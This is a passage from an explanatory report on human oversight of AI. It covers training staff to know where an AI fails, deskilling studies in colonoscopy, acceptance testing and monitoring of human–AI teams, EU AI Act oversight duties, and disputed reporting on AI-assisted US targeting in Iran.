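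| Several reviewers make the AI's mistakes | Let one reviewer work without the AI or with a different one | Their errors overlap less, and the final decision is more accurate |

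## Training people and keeping their skills

To follow an AI on the right cases, people have to know where it fails, how accurate they are themselves, and which kind of case they are looking at. The screening AI in the earlier example is right on 95% of images of ordinary breast tissue and 75% of images of dense tissue, and the clinic sees equal numbers of both. A radiologist who is right on 85% of each should follow the AI on ordinary tissue and their own judgement on dense tissue. Together they would get 90% right, compared with 85% for either alone. A colleague who is right on only 70% of dense images should follow the AI on those too, even though it does worse on them than on ordinary tissue.

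Radiologists also have to recognise which kind of case they are looking at. If the first radiologist mistakes one image in five for the other kind, the team's accuracy falls from 90% to 88%. Dense tissue is fairly easy to see, but many of the cases that AI systems handle badly are harder to recognise, so people need practice at spotting them.

### What feedback adds

People learn to work with an AI largely by finding out whether they and the AI were right, but most experiments don't give them this feedback. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) re-analysed the 74 studies in the 2024 meta-analysis that found negative synergy on average. Only 10 gave any participants the right answer after each case (outcome feedback). The typical study had one session, no practice and about 30 cases.

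| Studies | Effect sizes | Synergy (g) | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, no feedback | 272 | −0.17 | −0.37 to 0.00 |
| All, with feedback | 98 | 0.12 | −0.28 to 0.34 |
| AI explanations, no feedback | 148 | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |
| AI explanations and feedback | 24 | 0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |

A 95% credible interval has a 95% chance of containing the true value if the model's assumptions hold. Only the interval for explanations without feedback lies clearly below zero, so the positive figure of 0.30 is much less certain than the negative one. The two figures differ by an estimated 0.60, with an interval from 0 to 0.94. Without explanations, feedback made no clear difference.

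Berger and colleagues suggest that explanations help mainly when people can learn how reliable the AI is. This is plausible, because convincing explanations for right and wrong answers look much alike until the outcome is known. But the result is correlational. No study randomly assigned participants to receive feedback or not, and the studies with feedback may have used tasks that suited teams better. The direction of the effect stayed the same when the researchers adjusted for other study features one at a time, but features they didn't record could still explain it.

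The analysis could also underestimate what people learn, because most studies averaged performance over the whole session, including the early cases. In three studies with results for each case, people learned to side with an AI that was better than they were, but only when they had informative signals to learn from. An organisation shouldn't count on a gain of 0.30, but the evidence is enough to justify giving people the right answers during training.

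### When the answer comes late or never

People learn most from feedback when it is accurate and quick, and when the case contains signs that predict the answer. But in many jobs it comes late, as with missed cancers, or never, as with refused loans. Feedback can also be one-sided. Radiologists who hear only about the women they recalled for more tests learn about their false alarms but not the cancers they missed, so recalling fewer women could look like an improvement.

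The simplest substitute for prompt feedback is a library of old cases with known outcomes, including images from women who later developed cancer. If nobody knows the outcome, several experts can agree on an answer without seeing the AI's. A trainer can check each statement in an AI agent's summary of a patient's history against the records. When a late outcome arrives, the system should send it to the person who judged the case, with the image, their first answer and the AI's advice, because they will probably have forgotten all three.

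These practical suggestions have weaknesses. For example, experts and the AI can make the same mistake, which training would then reinforce. A hospital should check that people improve on new cases with confirmed outcomes, not only on cases in the library.

### Teaching people where the AI fails

In *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) asked 20 people whether they would use a language model's answer to each of 20 multiple-choice questions. The participants then studied descriptions of the model's strengths and weaknesses and judged the same questions again. Eighteen got better at predicting when the model would fail.

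The lessons also misled people on some subjects. Accuracy at predicting failures rose from 13% to 87% on questions about global facts, but fell from 64% to 12% on moral scenarios and from 50% to 8% on machine learning. People seem to have applied some descriptions to the wrong questions. Training should therefore include cases that look like a known weakness but that the AI gets right.

The experiment had no control group, so some of the improvement may come from seeing the questions twice. It also used GPT-3.5-turbo, a very old model. In an earlier study by Mozannar and others, similar lessons did not make people more accurate at answering questions with help from the same model. Both results can be true, because someone may realise that the AI is probably wrong and still not know the answer, in which case staff need someone else to ask.

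Stringham and colleagues propose two measures for deciding which weaknesses are worth teaching:

coverage = AI errors in this group of cases / all AI errors

error ratio = AI errors in this group / right AI answers in this group

Suppose an AI makes 100 errors in 1,000 cases, and 40 of those errors are on a set of 100 blurred photos. A rule about blurred photos would then have a coverage of 40% of the AI's errors and an error ratio of 0.67 (40 wrong answers to 60 right ones). But the AI is still right on 60% of those photos, so people should overrule it there only if they are right more often than that.

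Large weaknesses like this may become rarer as AI improves. On a set of school maths problems, GPT-3.5-turbo had an error ratio of at least 0.5 on five types of problem, which accounted for 38% of its errors. The newer GPT-4o had only one such type, which accounted for 11% of its errors. The remaining errors are more scattered and harder to turn into a rule, and each model update can make the old rules wrong.

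Trainees should also see the AI fail. If it is right 95% of the time, someone who practises on 30 ordinary cases has a 21% chance of seeing no failures. Trainers can add failures to the practice cases, but should tell trainees how often the AI fails in real use, because trainees may otherwise trust it too little afterwards. Noticing failures isn't enough, as Vicente and Matute's participants showed.

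### A training sequence

The following sequence combines this evidence with practical judgement.

| Stage | What people do | When to move on |
|---|---|---|
| Practice alone | Judge about 40 cases of each main kind without AI and see the right answer after each | They can estimate roughly how accurate they are on each kind |
| Practice with advice | Judge new cases, see the advice, give a final answer and immediately see the right one | They usually follow whichever partner is better on that kind of case |
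| Planted failures | Deal with wrong advice, missing warnings and a complete breakdown, mixed with similar cases that the AI gets right | They catch more errors without losing more right answers than they gain |
| Checks at intervals | Judge a normal mix of new cases after one month, after three months and after each major update | Results stay close to those at the end of training |

The first stage provides a baseline but probably does little to stop people from copying the AI's errors, since practising alone did not prevent this in Vicente and Matute's earlier experiment with a simulated AI. The baseline is also rough. Someone who gets 34 of 40 cases right has an accuracy of 85%, give or take about 11 percentage points, so trainers should act only on large differences between a person and the AI.

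### AI literacy courses

A general course on how AI works doesn't replace practice with a particular system. People can know a lot about AI and still rely on it badly, and they are poor judges of how much they know. *Beyond AI Literacy* pooled three studies that compared people's ratings of their own AI literacy with their scores on a test. The average correlation was 0.055 (95% confidence interval −0.047 to 0.156). The three studies came from one research programme, so the exact figure may not hold elsewhere, but it doesn't support employers using self-ratings to decide who needs training.

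Tests of knowledge are more useful than self-ratings. In one study that the review describes, a 20-question test predicted people's performance on generative AI tasks better than their ratings of their own skill with ChatGPT did. The physicians in Pakistan had all taken an AI course, but they still did worse when some of ChatGPT's recommendations were wrong. Because every physician had taken the course, we can't tell from the trial whether they would have done even worse without it.

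Knowledge of the job matters too. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that gaps in knowledge contribute to diagnostic errors about as much as cognitive biases do, and that training aimed only at reducing bias has had inconsistent results. A warning about automation bias won't help a doctor recognise a rare disease if they never learned what it looks like.

Supervising AI agents requires further skills, such as limiting an agent's permissions, noticing when its plan is out of date and checking that it did what it reports. *Beyond AI Literacy* found no validated test that covers all these skills. An employer can set a practical exercise instead. For example, the exercise could simulate a clinic closing halfway through an appointment agent's task, and the employer could watch whether the clerk stops the agent.

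### Does using AI erode skill?

The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021. After that, the AI was on or off depending on the date. The researchers compared the adenoma detection rate in examinations without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. This rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer.

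The detection rate without AI fell from 28.4% of 795 examinations to 22.4% of 648, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. The average number of advanced (more dangerous) adenomas found hardly changed.

The number of examinations also rose over the same period, from 795 to 1,382, after Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022 and the centres could take more patients from their waiting lists. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggested that the extra workload could have affected the results (Science Media Centre Spain, 2025). The drop was also largest at the two centres with the highest initial rates (12.1 and 8.4 points, compared with about 1 and 4 at the others). Unusually high rates tend to fall towards the average even when nobody's skill has changed.

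The results with AI raise another doubt. Doctors using AI in the second period found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, compared with 28.4% without AI in the first. If only their unaided skill had declined, the AI should have made up for at least some of the loss and might have raised the rate above 28.4%. A difference in patients or workload could have lowered the second-period rates both with and without AI. Weaker skills could also have reduced detection even with AI, because the AI can mark only what the doctor brings into view.

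Two other studies found no lasting loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period of using AI. The table shows how often they found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
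|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's rate changed significantly between the first and last periods, but the confidence interval for the experienced doctors includes a fall of about five points. The less experienced doctors gained many months of ordinary practice during the study, which could have hidden some loss of skill. Several of them also did few examinations in the last period.

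Okumura and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, compared 2,356 examinations with AI and 2,356 without it at one Japanese centre over three years. Detection without AI did not decline. Doctors who had started with high detection rates continued to improve, while those who had started with low rates showed no significant change. Here too, ordinary experience may have offset a loss of skill.

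Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect in Poland may have been temporary, because those doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. The Japanese results fit this explanation less well, since that centre also kept using AI throughout. The studies give organisations good reason to monitor unaided skill, but they don't show that routine use of AI generally destroys it.

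### Losing a skill, never learning it and giving it up

*Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* (2026) uses three terms from Berzin and Topol. Deskilling is losing an ability, and never-skilling is failing to develop one because the AI does the work people would have learned it from. Mis-skilling is learning the AI's mistakes, as happened when people kept a simulated AI's bias after researchers switched the AI off. These risks aren't limited to trainees, because even an experienced doctor may never have learned to recognise a rare condition.

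A before-and-after test can detect the loss of a skill, but not never-skilling, in which a trainee never acquires the skill. To detect that, an evaluator has to compare the unaided performance of trainees who learned with AI and trainees who learned without it. There is little evidence of this kind. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists* (2026) pooled five trials with 3,158 patients and found that trainees detected more adenomas while using AI. It identifies their later performance without AI as the priority for research. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, report that trainees who had learned with AI performed better in later colonoscopies, but their study was retrospective and covered only six doctors.

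Until better evidence exists, it seems sensible for trainees to do enough work alone to reach the required standard before they use AI routinely. They can still learn from it by answering first and then comparing their answer with the AI's.

People can also give up a skill for good reasons. *Reclaiming human clinical reasoning in generative AI-enabled healthcare* (2026) describes doctors letting AI extract data so that they can concentrate on complex judgements and talking to patients. Giving up a skill is reasonable if staff can check the result in another way, have a backup when the AI fails, and don't need the skill for other work. For example, a clerk doesn't have to remember every clinic's opening hours if the booking system lists them. But a radiologist who has to catch the cancers an AI misses still needs to be able to read images.

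### How often to practise

Regular work without AI may not be enough to keep a skill. The Polish doctors did 47% of their examinations without AI in the second period, so if they did lose skill, frequent unaided work did not prevent it. Practice should therefore include feedback, and the organisation should measure whether it preserves skill.

A hospital can decide how often staff should practise without AI by measuring how quickly their performance falls. It can test everyone before the AI arrives, then retest one third of the staff after one month, another third after two and the rest after three, all on new cases without AI. Each person is retested only once because monthly tests would give them practice and could hide the decline. Suppose the average score is 88% at first, and 87%, 85% and 82% in the three groups. If the hospital requires at least 84%, staff should practise at least every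 two months. If each group has only a few people, these averages could easily be off by several points, so monthly practice would be safer at first.

| When | What to do |
|---|---|
| Before the AI arrives | Test everyone alone on each main kind of case |
| First three months | Retest a different third of staff each month, and give feedback after each test |
| After that | Hold practice sessions without AI at the interval the tests support, starting with the shorter option if in doubt |
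| Every six months | Test everyone alone on new cases, including a complete AI failure |
| After a long absence or a change in duties | Test before the person returns to work that depends on the skill |

If scores stay well above the minimum for a year, the hospital can try a longer interval with some of the staff. If someone's score falls below the minimum, they should practise more often, and a colleague should check their unaided work until the score recovers.

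Records of ordinary work are usually too noisy to detect a loss of skill. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in adenoma detection from 28.4% to 22.4%, a hospital would need about 820 examinations in each period. A department can reach that number, but one doctor rarely can. Okumura and colleagues tracked performance with a running tally called CUSUM. If the expected detection rate is 28%, the tally goes up by 0.72 after an examination that finds an adenoma and down by 0.28 after one that doesn't. A doctor who finds adenomas in 20 of 100 examinations ends up at −8. Chance alone would produce a shortfall that large about one time in 20, so it is a reason to test the doctor but doesn't prove that skill has been lost.

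Practising without AI on real patients also makes their care worse if the AI helps. Budzyń and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 20 trials in which AI raised adenoma detection by 8.1 percentage points. At that rate, doing one examination in ten without AI would lower the average detection rate by about 0.8 points. Radiologists can avoid this problem by practising on archived images. Recorded colonoscopies let doctors practise spotting adenomas but not handling the camera, so they also need a simulator or some supervised examinations without AI.

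## Testing the team before use and monitoring it afterwards

Trained staff using an accurate AI can still perform poorly in real conditions. The National Academies committee cites a system that examines photographs of the eye for diabetic retinopathy, a disease that can cause blindness. In controlled tests, the system was about as accurate as human specialists. But when Beede and colleagues (2020) studied it in clinics in Thailand, they found problems that, in the committee's view, made it unusable there.

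Nurses often had to take the photographs in rooms that weren't dark enough, and the system rejected about a fifth of the images. Slow internet connections delayed the results for other patients. An accuracy test on clear, archived images can't reveal either problem. If a system grades 80 of 100 patients and gets 95% of those grades right, only 76 patients receive a correct result.

Beede and colleagues recommended field research with users before and alongside the technical tests, and noted that no rule required it at the time. The committee cites work by Singer and others on successful clinical tools, whose developers had repeatedly consulted the people who would use them.

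### The acceptance test

An organisation uses an acceptance test to decide whether to start using a system. Suppose a hospital is considering an AI that marks fractures on X-rays in its emergency department. The doctors who would use the AI should take the test, including those who had no part in choosing it. They should work on the hospital's own screens, with the usual interruptions and no more time per image than they get on a busy night.

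The test needs ordinary cases in their usual proportions, to measure accuracy, time and workload. It also needs planted failures, such as a false mark, an unmarked fracture or a complete breakdown. The ordinary cases should come first, so that the planted failures don't affect how carefully doctors check the ordinary ones.

The hospital should analyse the two sets separately. Suppose doctors are right on 96% of the cases the AI gets right and 55% of those it gets wrong. If the AI is right 85% of the time in ordinary work, the team's accuracy will be 0.85 × 96% + 0.15 × 55% ≈ 90%. In a test where half the advice is wrong, the same doctors would score 75.5%.

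The hospital should also write down the pass marks before anyone sees the results, or it may be tempted to excuse a poor score from a product it already likes. The marks below are examples, not established safety limits.

| What the test measures | Example of a pass mark |
|---|---|
| Outcome | Doctors with the AI miss fewer fractures than doctors alone, without more false alarms |
| Reliance | RSR of at least 0.50 and RAIR of at least 0.70 |
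| Workload | The unweighted NASA-TLX score rises by no more than 5 points |
| Breakdown | Nine doctors in ten notice within five minutes that the AI has stopped working |
| Differences between groups | The gap in missed fractures between older and younger patients is no wider than without the AI |

A good result on one measure shouldn't make up for failure on another. If the doctors work faster but accept most of the AI's errors, the hospital should change the display, the training or the division of work, and then test again with new cases.

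### How many cases the test needs

The number of cases needed to estimate a proportion p, with 95% confidence, is

n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) / margin²

For an RSR near 0.55 and a margin of 0.10 either way, this gives 3.84 × 0.55 × 0.45 / 0.01, or about 96 cases. Only cases where the doctor is initially right and the AI is wrong count towards RSR. If these make up 10% of ordinary cases, the hospital would need about 960 ordinary cases to get 96 of them. Halving the margin to 0.05 would require four times as many cases.

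That is why testers plant errors. They still need more than the target number, because a planted error counts only if the doctor's first answer was right. If doctors working alone get 80% of the images with planted errors right, testers need 120 answers on those images to get 96 that count.

The margin of error also affects the pass mark. If the doctors' observed RSR is 0.55 on 96 cases, the confidence interval runs from 0.45 to 0.65, so the true figure could be below 0.50. They would have to score about 0.60 to show that it is at least 0.50.

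These calculations assume that every answer is independent, but answers from one person are not. A doctor who trusts the AI too much will probably do so in case after case. If each person contributes m cases, testers have to multiply the required number by

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ICC

The intraclass correlation (ICC) is the share of the variation in answers that comes from differences between people. If it is 0.1, 12 doctors with eight cases each provide 96 answers with a design effect of 1.7, which carry only as much information as 56 independent answers. The margin of error grows from 0.10 to 0.13. To get back to 0.10, the 12 doctors would need 36 cases each, or 432 answers in all. With 24 doctors, six cases each would be enough, or 144 answers in all.

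Recruiting more people is therefore usually better than giving the same people more cases. Answers to the same image are related too. If all 24 doctors see the same six planted errors, the result depends heavily on those six images, so testers should draw the errors from a larger set.

Small tests provide little information about rare, serious errors. If doctors make no serious error in n independent cases, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, so a perfect score on 100 cases is compatible with an error rate of 3%. Comparing groups also takes many cases. If doctors miss about 10% of fractures, a test with 100 fractures in each of two age groups measures the difference in miss rates only to within about 8 percentage points. Measuring it to within 4 points takes about 430 fractures in each group.

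### Human readiness levels

Engineers often grade a new technology on nine technology readiness levels, from a basic idea to a system ready for use. The Human Factors and Ergonomics Society's standard 400, published in 2021 with the American National Standards Institute, adds nine human readiness levels. Yalim and Handley (2025), in *Application of the Human Readiness Levels to AI Intensive Systems*, describe them as a measure of whether a technology is ready for the people who will operate and maintain it.

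The two scales run in parallel. At level 4, engineers test the technology's components in a laboratory, while human factors specialists model the work, test parts of the task and compare possible designs, according to Sandia National Laboratories. Level 8 requires tests with the completed system and representative users. According to *A Primer on the Human Readiness Level Scale (ANSI/HFES 400-2021)*, a system reaches level 9 through successful use "across the operational envelope with systematic monitoring of human system performance".

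A buyer should ask for both numbers. The retinopathy system would have scored well on technology when it arrived in Thailand, but nobody had yet shown that nurses could use it in those clinics. The US Department of Defense has adopted the standard, and one of its engineering directors said the department previously had no way to quantify this kind of maturity.

The scale describes how much evidence a developer has gathered, so it doesn't replace a local acceptance test. A system that reached level 9 in large city hospitals may never have been tested on a night shift in a small rural hospital.

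### Signs to monitor

After the system goes into use, the hospital should log how often doctors override the AI, how long they spend checking its advice, and the correct answer once it is known. Like the switching rate, the override rate alone doesn't show whether people chose the right cases. Suppose doctors override the AI in 60 of 1,000 cases in a month, and later scans show that the AI was wrong in 36 of those 60. The overrides prevented 36 errors and caused 24, for a net gain of 12 right answers.

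The hospital also needs to check advice that doctors accepted. Suppose a specialist re-reads a random 100 of the 940 accepted cases and finds 4 AI errors. That suggests that doctors accepted about 38 errors in the month and that they caught roughly half of the AI's mistakes. A sample this small is compatible with anything from about 10 to 90 accepted errors, but several months of samples will narrow the range.

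| Pattern | What it may mean | What to check next |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer overrides and less checking time | The AI has improved, or doctors have stopped checking | A random sample of accepted advice |
| More overrides | The AI has become worse on some cases, or one bad error has shaken doctors' trust | Whether the overrides are right |
| More checking time, but no more overrides | Doctors doubt the advice but can't tell what is wrong with it | The display, and doctors' own accounts |
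| Much less checking late in a shift | The caseload is too high | Errors by time of day |
| Most overrides are mistakes | Doctors are following an outdated rule about the AI's weaknesses | Which kinds of case they override |
| Many more overrides for one group of patients | The AI is worse for that group, or doctors treat its advice differently | Error rates and outcomes by group |

Some changes in the override rate are due to chance. If the true rate is 6%, the rate in 1,000 independent cases will nearly always fall between about 4% and 8%. The hospital can investigate when a month's rate falls outside that range, or when the rate moves in one direction for several months in a row. It should also decide beforehand which results would make it suspend the system.

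Users can notice problems that don't show up in the numbers. The National Academies committee recommends keeping a register where users and supervisors report odd or wrong behaviour, and analysing the entries regularly. It also suggests mapping which later steps would suffer if the AI failed, and employing people whose job is to maintain AI systems, as the military does for aircraft. Their tasks would include looking for concept drift, a change in the relationship between the data an AI receives and the right answer. For example, a fracture detector might get worse after the hospital buys a new X-ray machine, even though nobody has changed the software.

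### Why an update calls for a new test

An update can raise an AI's accuracy and still make it more dangerous in some cases. Suppose a new version of the fracture detector makes 70 errors on 1,000 archived images, down from 100. It might have corrected 50 of the old errors and introduced 20 new ones. The doctors have learned to follow the AI on images like those 20, and they may keep overruling it on images like the 50 it now gets right.

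The hospital should first run both versions of the AI on the same archived cases and look at the images where their answers differ. This costs little because it needs no doctors, but it can't show how doctors will respond to a new pattern of errors or a more persuasive explanation. A sample of doctors should then repeat the reliance part of the acceptance test. A full test makes sense if the new errors are serious, if they fall on cases doctors rarely check, or if the update changes what the AI is allowed to do.

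The hospital can do none of this testing or monitoring if the supplier changes the model without warning. The contract should require the supplier to give notice of updates, record which version produced each piece of advice, and let the hospital keep the old version until it has finished testing the new one.

### What the rules require

*Article 14* of the European Union's AI Act, in the European Commission's text as amended to July 2026, requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people responsible must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it safely. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, which the article mentions by name. For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, two competent people must separately confirm a match before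 anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control.

These duties don't apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already need outside safety approval, such as many medical devices. Systems already in use by those dates must comply only if their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if it doesn't. The regulation also softened a duty that already applies. Organisations no longer have to ensure that their staff know enough about AI, but they must take measures to help them learn.

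Organisations that use high-risk systems will have their own duties from the same dates. The European Commission's *Article 26* text requires them to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, monitor the system, and suspend its use if they have reason to believe it poses a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. They must also keep its logs for at least six months. That minimum is too short for a screening programme, which may discover a missed cancer years later.

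Article 14 sets no limit on over-reliance. People in several experiments copied an AI's errors even when they knew it was fallible, so a developer who tries to meet the article's requirement on automation bias with a warning may not prevent the problem. An organisation that wants to know whether its staff can oversee a system still has to test them. AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency, has published a guide to applying the article, but the guide refers to the 2024 text, so readers should take the dates from the amended version.

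The US Food and Drug Administration's 2016 guidance on human factors in medical devices recommends that at least 15 people from each group of users test the final design in realistic conditions. With 15 people, a problem that affects one user in ten has a 79% chance of appearing at least once. Fifteen people are enough to find common difficulties but too few to estimate RSR well. US aviation rule 25.1302 requires cockpit equipment on large aircraft to behave predictably, let the crew intervene and help them manage errors that designers can reasonably expect.

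### AI-supported targeting in Iran

The EU's AI Act does not cover systems used only for military purposes, and the armed forces have used AI at a faster pace than most hospitals would. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*, by US Air Force officer Patricia Brennan, reports that in the US campaign against Iran that began on 28 February 2026, American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and more than 13,000 in 38 days.

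The campaign's central software was Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines intelligence from many sources and recommends targets. Klare (2026) reports in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that, according to senior officials, it also helped choose weapons. AI's speed had clear military benefits. Brennan cites a commander who said that AI had cut the time needed to send threat warnings to aircraft from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds.

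A thousand strikes in a day is one every 86 seconds. Reviewers may have had longer than that for each target, because many people work in parallel and planners can prepare targets before a war. But the reviews still require a lot of staff time. If one careful review takes two hours, a thousand reviews take 250 eight-hour shifts.

On the first day, a missile strike hit a girls' school in the city of Minab. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) puts the deaths at 156, including 120 children, though other counts differ. The Washington Post (2026) reported in March that the initial US investigation pointed to an American strike, probably caused by an intelligence error. The Pentagon had not released its findings by late November.

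The Pentagon says that Maven does not select targets independently and that human commanders decide on strikes. Press reports agree that the intelligence on the school was out of date. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* summarises Bloomberg reporting that military databases still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility. According to a *Los Angeles Times* account relayed by The Decoder, an analyst had noticed changes at the site years earlier, but others missed the analyst's note and the military's systems did not share information.

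The AI's part in the mistake is disputed. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) reports Bloomberg's finding that Maven recommended the site. It also reports that retired general David Petraeus believes a person made the final decision. Both could be true, and neither shows how carefully anyone checked the recommendation. O'Connor notes that some media reports blame ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. Without the Pentagon's findings, outsiders can't tell how long reviewers had, what they saw or how often they rejected a target.

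If the reports about the database are right, human approval alone was a weak safeguard. Like the clerk in the hospital example, reviewers needed a separate source to check the recommendation against.

The military's changes partly address this. According to The Yeshiva World's summary, Central Command, the Pentagon and Palantir have made dozens of changes to Maven, which can now re-examine the underlying intelligence, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is civilian. Analysts also get more public information about civilian activity, and the procedures for refreshing planned targets before a strike are stricter. But Maven still can't correct the official databases itself. Brennan argues that analysts must also know when to question the machine.

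Critics want the human side of the work to change. Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told O'Connor that operators have very little time to review targets, and that leaders have confused the speed and scale of strikes with success. Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that witnesses at a congressional hearing in September also warned that human approval may not be enough. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, said the biggest risk was that nobody checks the results afterwards, and he wants militaries to ask suppliers for features that help prevent civilian deaths.

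The US military had reduced the staff who did such work. *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) reports that in 2025 the military ended a programme that called for mapping where civilians were before an attack. *Pentagon Slashed Civilian Harm Reduction Staff and Is Instead Using AI* (Zhang, 2026) reports that Central Command's civilian-harm team went from ten people to one. Cuts like these make it harder to judge the effect of the AI alone.

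Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, argues that there is no evidence Maven has reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. A rise in deaths doesn't prove that the AI caused it, since the number and type of strikes also affect the death toll. But supporters who point only to Maven's speed haven't shown that it reduces harm or improves accuracy either. According to 2024 Pentagon data cited by Air Force Times, Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. Those figures are too old to describe the current system, and they don't cover analysts working with Maven.

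More than 100,000 personnel now use Maven, according to a Pentagon official (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*), so the military has enough users to test the human-AI team properly. It could give analysts a realistic flow of simulated targets, including some former military buildings that are now schools or clinics, and measure how many of these errors they catch at different speeds. Commanders could then set the pace of strikes to one at which analysts still catch them.
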